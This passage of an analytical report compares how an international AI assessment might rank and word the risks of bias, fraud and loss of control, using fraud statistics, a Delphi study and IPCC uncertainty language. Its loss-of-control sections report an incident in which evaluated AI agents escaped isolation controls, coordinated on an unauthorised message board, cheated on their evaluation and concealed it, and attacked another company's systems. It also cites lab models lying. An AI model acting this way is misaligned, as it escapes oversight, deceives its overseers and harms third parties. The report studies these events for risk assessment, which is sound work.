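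Assessors will rarely be able to do such calculations for a real decision. The National Academies expected that only a small proportion of the EPA's assessments would suit a formal calculation, because it requires clear decision rules, prior estimates of the uncertainty and agreement on how to value the outcomes. It also requires the analyst to predict how a decision-maker would respond to new information. An international AI assessment, with readers in more than 190 countries, meets almost none of these requirements.

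The 2009 report therefore recommended a structured argument in words, which an AI assessment could use too. For each finding that might go in the summary, an author completes one sentence: "If readers learned this, some of them would do A instead of B, and the result would be better because of C." If the author can't name A and B, the finding probably belongs in the chapter rather than the summary.

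### Known remedies and open questions

People use "decision relevance" in two senses, which can lead to opposite rankings of risks. A risk may be relevant because readers can act on it now, which favours risks with known remedies, or because learning more about it would change what readers do, which favours open questions with high stakes.

The invented precaution shows how the rankings differ. If a harm is known to have a 5% chance, taking the precaution saves 4 on average, and further research into the probability is worth nothing. If the chance is either 0.1% or 5%, taking the precaution now saves only 1.55 on average, but research is worth 0.45. The well-understood harm would therefore come first in a report organised around what readers can do today, but second in one organised around what they still need to find out.

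Mistranslation in hospitals and engineered pandemics plausibly differ in how much better evidence would affect decisions. A hospital whose software translates "antibiotics" as "insecticides" can have a speaker of the language check the instructions, and a more precise error rate would probably not change that response. A government might decide differently about restricting the most capable models if it learned how much AI helps an untrained person make a biological weapon.

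Using either sense alone leads assessors to neglect important risks. If they consider only what readers can act on, a severe risk without a remedy drops out of the report, and fewer people will look for a remedy. The National Academies described a similar effect at polluted sites, where chemicals that researchers had not studied enough were often missing from the assessment and so did not affect decisions. The 1996 report advised assessors to mention relevant outcomes they can't analyse, so that readers don't assume the risk is zero. But if assessors consider only the value of learning more, the report will consist mostly of research questions and neglect well-understood harms that governments have not yet dealt with.

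Asking who lacks the information makes the two senses easier to combine. When researchers know of a remedy but ministers don't, a clear sentence in the report's summary may do more good than another study. When nobody knows the answer, the report can only explain what is at stake and what evidence would settle the question, so follow-up work matters more. When ministers have rejected a remedy as too expensive, describing it again will probably achieve little, though evidence of a cheaper version might help.

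Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who was responsible for addressing each risk, considering who could address it, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. The answers can help an assessor identify who should read the assessment. The experts' estimates with and without pragmatic mitigations also give a rough idea of how far those readers could reduce each risk. But the experts may have had different policies in mind, so the estimates don't show which remedies would work, and finding that out takes separate research.

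### Who chooses the decisions?

Choosing which decisions to consider is partly political. An AI assessment could list "whether to license the most capable models" among its readers' decisions, but governments that oppose licensing may see this as lobbying, as may supporters if the question is left out.

Assessors who don't list the decisions they want to inform are still choosing among them. Any attempt to inform a decision starts from some formulation of the problem, as the National Academies observe, even if nobody has stated it. At Yucca Mountain, officials assumed the question was whether the site was safe, which suited people who had already decided to bury the waste. Assessors can't avoid making such a choice, but they can make it unfairly. A published list at least lets readers see whose decisions are missing, and it should include the option of doing nothing.

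A body that has to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy, like the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also has to keep a list of decisions from turning into advice. It could report how bad a harm would have to be to justify a precaution, and leave governments to judge whether the harm is that bad. For example, if scientists put the probability of a harm at 2% and know of a precaution that would prevent it, they can report that the precaution is worthwhile for anyone who considers the harm more than 50 times as bad as the burden of the precaution.

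Sutton's more recent work comes closer to advice. In February 2026 he and eight co-authors called in *Nature* for a global assessment of avoidable climate risks, arguing that the IPCC's reports are science assessments, not risk assessments. The Met Office's *Global call to action* (2026) says the new assessment should help governments and citizens understand the urgency of reducing emissions, and quotes Sutton's hope that it would "motivate us all". That may be a reasonable aim for climate scientists, since governments have already agreed to limit warming. Governments have no comparable agreement on AI, so an AI panel that tried to motivate them would find it hard to claim it was only informing them.

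The National Academies' main proposed safeguard is to consult readers when deciding what the report will cover. The 2009 report recommended bringing decision-makers, affected groups and assessors together at the start, and the Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) agreed that this planning should come first. Governments can help choose the questions scientists investigate, but they should have no say in the findings. Because powerful readers may try to influence both, the 1996 report insisted on protecting the analysis from political pressure.

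Assessors also need to consult people who have no power to act. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but assigned most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. If assessors asked only the responsible groups which decisions mattered, they might never hear about some harms. The 1996 report suggested working with representatives of affected groups and paying for those who could not otherwise afford to take part.

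This takes time and money, and an annual report has little of either. The 2009 report acknowledged that the parties won't always agree on the scope, and that delaying an assessment until they do may not be in the public interest. For an AI assessment, a short consultation before each edition seems more realistic than a long one every few years, particularly because the decisions change quickly.

Readers in different countries also face different decisions. According to the UN Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Research on how to test a model before release is therefore directly useful to a few governments. The others are more likely to be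 deciding which systems to buy for schools and clinics and how to monitor them.

Weighting findings by the number of countries that could use them would favour advice for buyers, but the decisions of two or three governments about the most capable models could affect everyone. Assessors can avoid some of this conflict by grouping readers by the decisions they face and looking for findings that serve several groups. For example, evidence that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test matters both to a regulator who runs tests and to a health ministry that relies on the results. Where the groups need different things, assessors can publish components that people can use separately, as the 2009 report suggested. One brief could cover testing models and another could cover buying them.

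## Ranking bias, fraud and loss of control under each principle

The evidence for the three test risks comes from very different sources. Fraud victims file complaints, which the police can count. People whom a biased system treats unfairly often don't know it, so researchers have to test the system. Evidence about loss of control came almost entirely from theory and laboratories until July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation broke into another company's computers.

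### Fraud: how much of the loss is due to AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to Alaska Native News' *Cryptocurrency and AI Scams Bilk Americans of Billions*, there were 22,364 of them, with losses of nearly $893 million. Losses from all complaints came to nearly $21 billion, including over $17.7 billion from cyber-enabled fraud. The AI-related losses are therefore about 5% of the fraud losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the $17.7 billion figure for all cybercrime, but it covers only cyber-enabled fraud.

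The share varies by type of fraud. The figures below come from Infosecurity Magazine, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and WMAR's *You’re on a hit list*.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Romance and confidence scams | Over $900 million | Over $19 million | 2% |
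| Impersonation by business email | Over $3 billion | Over $30 million | 1% |

Calls in which a scammer clones the voice of a relative in distress are probably the best-known kind of AI fraud, but they cost victims a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related losses. Investment scams account for about 70%. An assessor with one page for fraud should probably spend most of it on investment scams.

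The extra loss caused by AI could be well above or well below $893 million. The FBI warns that the 5% figure may be too low, and victims can report the use of AI only if they notice it. iTnews infers from the investment figures that most victims can't recognise AI, but the figures would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use it. A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't prove that the scam would have failed without it, since a scammer who now writes to victims with a chatbot may have robbed just as many people with a template.

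These figures show little sign so far that AI makes each scam more costly. The average loss was about $39,900 per AI-related complaint and about $39,100 for all cyber-enabled fraud. AI doesn't obviously explain the growth in losses either. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion in a year, and AI-related losses would account for only a fifth of that increase even if there had been none the year before. An FBI agent told WMAR that some of the longer-term rise "may be new reporting". But if victims often fail to notice AI, both comparisons understate its effect.

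Unreported fraud is a larger problem for anyone who wants a total. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the $20.9 billion reported to the FBI with an estimate of $150 billion, and Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) gives estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If AI's share of those sums is also 5%, AI-related losses are $7.5 billion or $25 billion a year. The higher figure is 28 times the FBI's figure for AI-related fraud, whereas attributing every reported fraud to AI would raise the FBI's figure 20-fold.

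### Bias: good tests and no total

An auditor can test a hiring tool for bias by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, the tool discriminates. Anyone can repeat the test, but it doesn't measure how many people missed out on a job because of the tool. To measure that, the auditor would need the employer's real decisions and some idea of whom the employer would have hired without the tool.

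A panellist in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks by Saeri and colleagues gave a medical example of the same difficulty. Some versions of the statistical formula doctors use to estimate kidney function overestimate it for certain groups, which makes patients in those groups less likely to get a transplant. The panellist put the resulting deaths at dozens to hundreds a year. An assessor has to decide whether to compare those deaths with a world in which every patient gets a more accurate but expensive blood test. Many of those patients have insurance that wouldn't pay for the test, and the panellist asked whether that should make the estimate of harm larger or smaller, but didn't answer.

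Estimates of the total harm from bias are guesses. Another panellist thought that unintentional bias in recruitment, insurance and lending was "sure to exceed $2 billion annually". The panellist also counted governments' deliberate use of biased systems against groups such as the Uyghurs, but conceded that others might class this as a different risk. The worst case is probably that large numbers of people lose jobs, loans and medical care, but if deliberate use is counted, it also includes the persecution of a whole people.

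The evidence that bias causes harm is strong, but the evidence on the total size of that harm is much weaker than for fraud. A low published total would be weak evidence that the harm is small, because the people harmed rarely have anything to report.

### Loss of control: the Hugging Face incident

In laboratory tests, researchers have observed AI models deceiving people or acting against instructions to reach a goal. One Delphi panellist cited experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which models lied for this reason. Such experiments are good evidence that models can behave this way under conditions that researchers design, but weak evidence of how often models would do so elsewhere or whether anyone could stop them.

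OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unplanned incident that occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of several of its models. The models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI, the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

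OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), and one of them summarised the findings under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026). From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the evaluation, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. According to METR, the agents also used the board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days.

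The incident shows that agents can escape their developer's controls, coordinate and harm a third party without being asked to. It meets this report's wider definition of loss of control, because OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days, but not the narrower definition by Bengio and colleagues, because the attack ended and OpenAI could investigate it afterwards. It is also poor evidence that the agents wanted power or independence. They spent days trying to get their cheating accepted, which suggests that they wanted a good score.

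The incident's implications for the risk of catastrophe are harder to judge. Nobody has published how many comparable evaluations passed without trouble, so we cannot estimate how often such incidents occur. The reduced safeguards also make it hard to infer how the models would behave in ordinary use. Optimists can argue that developers will keep the safeguards on, while pessimists can reply that controls built for the purpose failed even in the developer's own laboratory.

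The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI in total. OpenAI could redact their report, although they say they flagged every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller investigation should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

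One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The investigator says this is a personal opinion, and the report's findings don't settle whether it is right. Still, there is now a partial precedent for loss of control outside the laboratory. There was none when most of the published forecasts were made.

### The Delphi figures

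Saeri and colleagues' panel rated discrimination, fraud and misalignment, the closest matches to these three risks. The study's text gives a figure for misalignment but only limits for discrimination and fraud. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's estimated chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 is between 5% and 10% for each of those two. Without the mitigations, it could be at most about 8 percentage points higher, because the mitigations lowered the estimate for misalignment by 8 points, which was among the largest reductions.

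| Risk as the panel defined it | Experts | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Under business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 100 | 5–10% | 5–18% |
| Fraud and scams | 93 | 5–10% | 5–18% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 9% | About 17% |

Under business as usual, misalignment probably ranks highest, though the limits also allow a tie. With mitigations, the order is unknown. Each of the three risks has a mean severity of at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth-ranked risk.

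A misaligned system acts against human goals or ethical standards, but people may still be able to control it. A chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking is misaligned, but its developer can withdraw it. People could also lose control of a network of AI systems even if none of them has a goal of its own. The panel rated that possibility under other headings, such as multi-agent risks. Under that heading, one panellist was less worried about a single powerful system than about many agents that divide up work and coordinate faster than humans can intervene. The Hugging Face incident resembles that description more than a lone machine pursuing a plan.

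The other two rows are also imperfect matches. The panel treated "unequal performance across groups" as a separate risk from discrimination, although both are forms of bias, and its fraud category included plagiarism and humiliating images.

The experts also disagreed about what they were rating. A panellist who researches AI fairness gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and therefore no chance of catastrophe. Another panellist wrote that AI scams "already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The study's threshold was $100 billion, so this panellist had apparently spread it over five years and was adding up many small losses. Anyone who imagined a single $100 billion event would have given fraud a far lower chance of catastrophe.

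Both this study and the Forecasting Research Institute's latest survey of AI catastrophe ended before the July incident, so neither group of forecasters could take it into account.

### The comparison

Comparing expected harm requires a total for each risk over the same period, here five years. At the rate reported to the FBI, AI-related fraud would cost Americans about $4.5 billion. At the Delphi panellist's guess of $20 billion a year, it would cost $100 billion worldwide. The comparable guess for bias is $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years, plus rights violations that have no agreed monetary value.

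Loss of control needs a different calculation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the lowest median among experts was a 0.08% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. That estimate covers every cause, including deliberate misuse. If we assume that loss of control accounts for a tenth of it, a share chosen to be low, the chance is 0.008%. Multiplying that by 800 million people, or 10% of humanity, gives 64,000 expected deaths.

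In the table, M marks a measurement or observation, E an estimate by experts, and J a judgement that another assessor might make differently. A cell that combines two of these has both letters.

| Principle | Bias | Fraud | Loss of control | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of evidence | Large literature (J) | 22,364 US complaints in a year (M) | Laboratory studies and one well-documented incident (J) | Bias and fraud, then loss of control |
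| Strength of evidence on the size of the harm | Limited (J) | Medium (J) | Very limited (J) | Fraud, bias, loss of control |
| Probability of any harm by 2030 | 100% (M) | 100% (M) | 100% in the wider sense (M) | Tie |
| Probability of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 5–18% (E) | 5–18% (E) | About 17%, for misalignment (E) | Loss of control probably first |
| Severity of the worst case | Persecution of whole groups (J) | Economic crisis (J) | Human extinction (J) | Loss of control, bias, fraud |
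| Expected harm over five years | $10 billion and violated rights (E) | $4.5 billion reported in the US (M), $100 billion worldwide (E) | 64,000 deaths (E, J) | Loss of control, fraud, bias |
| Decision relevance: readers can act now | High (J) | High (M, J) | Low for most readers (J) | Fraud, bias, loss of control |
| Decision relevance: learning more could change decisions | Medium (J) | Low to medium (J) | High (J) | Loss of control, bias, fraud |

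Loss of control ranks first under four of the principles and last under three, so the choice of principle affects its rank more than the rank of bias or fraud. Bias never ranks first on its own, so a report that followed any one of these orders would rarely lead its summary with bias, even though bias affects people every day. This is partly because the table has no rows for rights or for who bears the harm, where bias would rank higher.

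The ranking by volume of evidence depends on what the assessor counts. Fraud is far ahead in number of incidents, but bias probably leads fraud in number of research papers, since fraud appears more often in police statistics than in academic studies.

If risks are ranked by how much readers can do about them, fraud comes first because one remedy has a recorded result. The FBI contacts people while a scammer is still targeting them. Alaska Native News reports that since 2024 this programme has notified more than 8,000 victims and, by the FBI's own estimate, reduced losses by more than $500 million. Officials in other countries could copy the programme. Bias comes a close second because a hospital or employer can test a system before buying it. Few governments can inspect the most capable models, so most readers can do little about loss of control except press the countries and companies that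 can inspect them.

The same programme explains why learning more about AI's part in fraud scores low. A warning helps a victim whether or not the scammer used AI, so a better estimate of the 5% wouldn't change the decision to send one, though it would matter to a government deciding whether to restrict voice-cloning tools. For bias, an estimate of the total is also of limited use, but a test of the tool a ministry is about to buy can decide the purchase. For loss of control, the answers to METR's open questions directly affect what developers and regulators do next. Developers can change particular training runs if those are the cause, and a government might reasonably want to delay the next model if the planned fixes don't work.

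### Changing one input at a time

These rankings depend most on the severity scale, because there is no natural way to rank 64,000 deaths against a sum of money. The table below gives the monetary value of a death above which loss of control has the greater expected harm. The first column of results uses the estimate above, and the second assumes a probability of catastrophe 100 times lower.

| AI-related fraud over five years | With 64,000 expected deaths | With 640 expected deaths |
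|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion (losses reported to the FBI as AI-related) | $70,000 | $7 million |
| $37.5 billion (5% of $150 billion a year) | $590,000 | $59 million |
| $88.5 billion (all fraud reported to the FBI) | $1.4 million | $138 million |
| $125 billion (5% of $500 billion a year) | $2.0 million | $195 million |

Whether loss of control ranks above fraud can depend on which of two respectable severity scales is used. The UK government's severity bands imply about £10 million per death. At roughly that value, loss of control outranks fraud in every row of the first column, whatever share of fraud is due to AI. The Delphi scale implies $100,000 per death, and at that value loss of control outranks only the fraud reported to the FBI as AI-related.

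With the lower probability of catastrophe, fraud ranks first in three of the four rows, even at £10 million per death. So raising AI's share of reported fraud from 5% to 100% doesn't change the order if the survey median is roughly right, but reverses it if the median is 100 times too high, which nobody can rule out.

The severity scale also affects the row on worst cases. All three risks tie on the Delphi scale because each can reach its top level, where "systemic oppression at global scale", a $100 billion loss and a million deaths count equally. Loss of control is far ahead if severity is measured in deaths without an upper limit.

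A longer time horizon has a limited effect on the expected-harm order. The lowest expert median probability that more than 10% of humanity dies rises 25-fold, from 0.08% by 2030 to 2% by 2100. Fraud at a constant rate would cause about 15 times as much loss over 75 years as over five. Expected harm from loss of control therefore grows somewhat faster than harm from fraud, but the order stays the same for readers who already ranked loss of control first.

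The horizon has a much larger effect on the probability of catastrophe if an assessor adds up small losses, as the Delphi panellist did. At $7.5 billion a year, losses from AI-related fraud pass $100 billion after a little over 13 years. Fraud's chance of "catastrophe" by 2050 is then close to 100%, which ranks it above loss of control. If the assessor requires a single event, the longer horizon does not have this effect. A report that compares probabilities of catastrophe for slow and sudden harms has to make clear whether it adds up losses or counts only single events.

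None of the four changes affects the order by strength of evidence, which depends on the studies and not on the size of the harm. The order by what readers can do now also stays the same. Loss of control still ranks first for the value of learning more, except where a precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile at every credible probability. Even then, research into which precautions work would be useful.

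### Sixty pages

Suppose a report has 60 pages for these three risks. A simple way to divide them by rank is in the ratio 3:2:1, which gives the first risk 30 pages, the second 20 and the third 10.

| Order | Bias | Fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| By strength of evidence | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| By the value of learning more | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Fraud and loss of control swap places, while bias comes second in both orders and so gets 20 pages each time. The ratio of 3 to 2 to 1 is arbitrary. With 5 to 3 to 1, the first risk would get about 33 pages and the last about 7, and bias would still get 20.

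Dividing the pages in proportion to expected harm gives far less stable results. If each death is valued at $10 million and financial harm is based on the panellists' worldwide guesses, loss of control would get about 51 pages, fraud 8 and bias less than one. If the probability of catastrophe were 100 times lower, fraud would get about 52 pages, bias 5 and loss of control 3.

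## Wording uncertainty so that it differs between risks

A reader who sees 30 pages on loss of control and 10 on fraud still can't tell whether the authors think loss of control is better documented, more probable or more harmful. That has to come from the wording. Suppose the authors hedge uniformly and put the same sentence in the summary three times, filling the gap with "unfair treatment", "fraud" and "a loss of human control":

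> AI could lead to …, which may have serious consequences, but experts disagree about how large the risk is and more research is needed.

Each version is true, and probably nobody on the panel will object to any of them, but the summary gives readers no reason to change how they rank the three risks.

### What readers can't recover

If an assessment says both that AI "could" lead to fraud and that it "could" lead to loss of control, readers who want to rank the risks by strength of evidence will underrate fraud. "Could" is true of anything with a probability above zero, including things that happen daily, but people expect a writer who knows that something happens to say so. "AI could lead to fraud" therefore makes a crime with more than 22,000 recorded complaints in a year sound hypothetical, and the same wording makes loss of control sound about as well established as fraud.

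Readers can't rank the risks by expected harm either, because the sentence includes neither a probability nor the size of the harm. "Serious consequences" could mean an emptied savings account or human extinction. If the distribution of harm has a fat tail, a sentence that omits the tail may omit most of the expected harm. Readers also can't tell from the hedged sentence which risks they can already act on.

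Hedging every risk in the same way is therefore inconsistent with any of these principles. If attention depends on evidence, the sentence on fraud should be the firmest of the three. If it depends on expected harm, the sentence on loss of control should state the worst case and how probable people think it is.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that readers may interpret the same probability word differently depending on how bad the consequences seem. "May" can therefore convey one probability in a sentence about extinction and another in a sentence about scams, even though the assessment's writers chose neither.

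### Why authors do it anyway

Panels have respectable reasons for vague wording. Forty people may have to agree on a text, and "may" lets someone who gives a risk a 1% chance sign the same sentence as someone who gives it 30%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, accept that words can bridge such disagreements and signal that no single value sums up the uncertainty. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, notes that most people avoid exact numbers because these can imply a false sense of precision. Using the same wording for every risk also looks neutral. A panel that calls one risk "well established" and another "conjectural" can expect complaints from people who worry about the second.

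The argument from consensus is the best of these, but it works only if readers interpret the agreed word roughly as the authors do. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations often vary more than the authors' opinions did. If so, the vague word adds more confusion than it avoids. The two panellists could also both sign a sentence that gives the panel's estimates as 1% to 30%. To get an honest range, the chair can have members write down their own estimates before the discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

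Caution justifies hedging only uncertain claims. Hedging a well-documented claim is also an error, though authors rarely get blamed for it. Hedging every claim equally makes weakly supported claims seem more certain than they are and well-supported ones seem less certain.

### Five things a hedge can be about

A hedge helps readers if they can tell which part of the claim is uncertain. For the three test risks, the uncertain parts differ a great deal:

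| What the hedge concerns | Bias | Fraud | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm occur? | Yes | Yes | A temporary loss has occurred, a permanent one has not |
| How common is it? | Nobody has a total | 22,364 US complaints in 2025, plus unreported cases | Unknown, because nobody has published how many similar tests went well |
| How large could it be? | Many people without jobs, loans or medical care | Billions of dollars a year | Up to human extinction |
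| How does it come about? | Known for systems that auditors have tested | Well known | Observed for a temporary loss, inferred for a permanent one |
| Do experts disagree, or not know? | They don't know the total | They don't know how much AI adds | They disagree about the probability and don't know whether safeguards will hold |

The hedge "experts disagree" is often misused because it can describe at least three situations: experts may read the same evidence differently, they may all agree that nobody knows, or they may be talking about different events.

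The last of these is common in discussions of loss of control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that significant loss of control events are already happening, and cites the OpenAI agents that took over part of the company's own computers. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who says that the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes too capable for humans to control does not seem to have happened. Both can be right because they define loss of control differently, so an assessment that reported only that experts disagree about whether it has occurred would wrongly suggest that they dispute the facts.

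Budescu and colleagues found the same problem in an IPCC sentence that called a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic currents very unlikely. Two readers may differ over what "very unlikely" means, or over what counts as large and abrupt. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define the event first and then say why it is uncertain, for example because measurements are unreliable, data are scarce or nobody fully understands the process. They also advise authors to say, where they can, how far research could reduce the uncertainty.

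### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's calibrated language keeps some of these uncertainties apart by using two scales. The confidence scale has five levels (very low, low, medium, high and very high) and concerns how well evidence and agreement support a finding. The likelihood scale concerns the probability of an outcome, and Mastrandrea and colleagues give this key:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
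| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, and the ranges overlap, so anything that is "very likely" is also "likely". "About as likely as not" means a probability of roughly one half, and authors may not use it to mean that they don't know. If they know little, they should report the level of evidence and agreement instead. "Limited evidence, high agreement" could describe a topic on which experts agree despite having few studies, and "medium evidence, low agreement" describes a real dispute.

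Authors should also be only as precise as their knowledge allows. If they know the direction of an effect but not its size, they should state their confidence in the direction. If they know more, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability. They should give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

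Under these rules, "criminals use AI for fraud" needs no qualifier, and a permanent loss of control probably can't be given a likelihood term. Authors could still assess the cause and the effect separately, as the guidance suggests for outcomes with severe consequences. They might have low confidence in any estimate of how likely people are to permanently lose control of a highly capable AI system, but much higher confidence that the harm could be extreme if that happened.

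Even where authors can use the likelihood scale, it is too coarse for extreme risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. If the harm is the death of everyone alive, the first means 80 million expected deaths and the second 8,000. The guidance encourages authors to report on the tails of a distribution, with numbers where possible, and for AI risks the numbers matter more than the likelihood terms.

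### How readers understood the words

Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the IPCC's probability words. They recruited 223 volunteers from a university community in Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

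One group saw only the sentences, and a second could open the IPCC's key at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's full range or a narrower one within it. These were the median estimates:

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Without numbers in the text | With numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
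| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, the same as "unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Having the key a click away helped only a little. For the four terms in the table, the ranges people gave fitted the IPCC's definitions 13.5% of the time with the key and 6.1% without it. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

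Readers who saw the narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges themselves. Their ranges for "very likely" were 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the full range. This is probably the most useful result for an AI assessment, because it suggests that readers respond when authors express more uncertainty about one claim than another.

A later survey by Budescu and others collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Budescu reports that in every sample, respondents took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. According to Fordham University, where he works, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Printing the numbers raised the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms from under a fifth to only about a third. It also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages, which is useful to a body that reports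 to the whole UN.

Readers tend to interpret probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, so words alone make risks look more alike, even when they are well chosen. A rare risk seems more likely than intended, and a near-certain one less likely. The experiments did not test "could" and "may", or sentences about AI, but words that have no key defining their probabilities are unlikely to be understood more accurately.

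Budescu recommends always printing a range beside the term, narrowing it when the evidence allows, and changing the IPCC's definitions to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, about 40% of interpretations matched definitions based on ordinary usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. An AI assessment with no established terms could adopt such definitions without any drawback. It shouldn't rely on a key at the front of the report, because people often ignore such guidelines, as *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out.

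### Three sentences from the International AI Safety Report

The charge that existing AI assessments hedge all risks in the same way can be tested against the summaries of the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition left out bias, so the sentence on bias comes from the 2025 edition. In it, Bengio wrote that general-purpose AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm, and that they "frequently" display biases concerning race, gender and other aspects of identity.

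Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people are misusing AI to generate content for scams and other crimes. They call the occurrence of such harms "well-documented" but add that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". This is a good hedge because it applies only to how common and severe the harms are, not to whether they occur.

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report word their uncertainty about loss of control differently. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the 2025 edition as saying that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it "a modest-likelihood risk that warrants attention due to its high severity". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote instead that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving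 in relevant areas.

These hedges differ in substance, so they can't be swapped between risks. It would be false to call a permanent loss of control well documented, or to say that some experts consider AI fraud implausible. The charge is therefore mostly wrong about the ordering of risks by evidence. The 2026 introduction states this order explicitly, saying that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust empirical evidence, while the evidence for others comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

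The criticism is stronger on expected harm, because none of these sentences includes a number. The 2025 sentence mentions likelihood and severity but doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell an even three-way split from one in which 90% of experts agree. The paragraph on loss of control in the 2026 summary doesn't describe the consequences. The nearest thing to a severity estimate is a general remark that the more uncertain risks "could be severe if they materialise", which applies equally to several of them.

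The statement about current capabilities has no hedge, and it rests on evidence published before December 2025. The agents' attack on Hugging Face came in July, five months after the report. The statement may still hold under the report's narrow definition of loss of control, but a minister who remembered only that current systems can't pose such risks would have been surprised by the attack, and a date in the sentence would have helped.

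### The UN Panel's brief

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released on 21 September 2026, deals with that attack. It shows how to word a conjectural risk for which there is new evidence. Its summary states as fact what the agents did between May and July, including that they tried to hide their cheating and that no human directed the individual steps.

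According to passages of the brief that appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, greater competence can reduce failures caused by a lack of knowledge. But it may worsen failures in which a system pursues a goal its user didn't intend, because the system becomes better at reaching that goal. The brief calls the incident "a documented example" of the second kind of failure.

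The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the brief doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Other assessments could include a similar statement, because readers often mistake "we don't know how likely it is" for "it is unlikely".

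The brief separates observation from conjecture less clearly in two places. It defines loss of control broadly enough to cover any case in which people can't dependably steer, limit or halt an autonomous AI system. The incident seems to meet that definition, yet the Panel describes it as a warning about one possible route to loss of control. Readers may wonder whether loss of control has already happened. The Panel could have avoided this by using separate terms for temporary and permanent loss of control.

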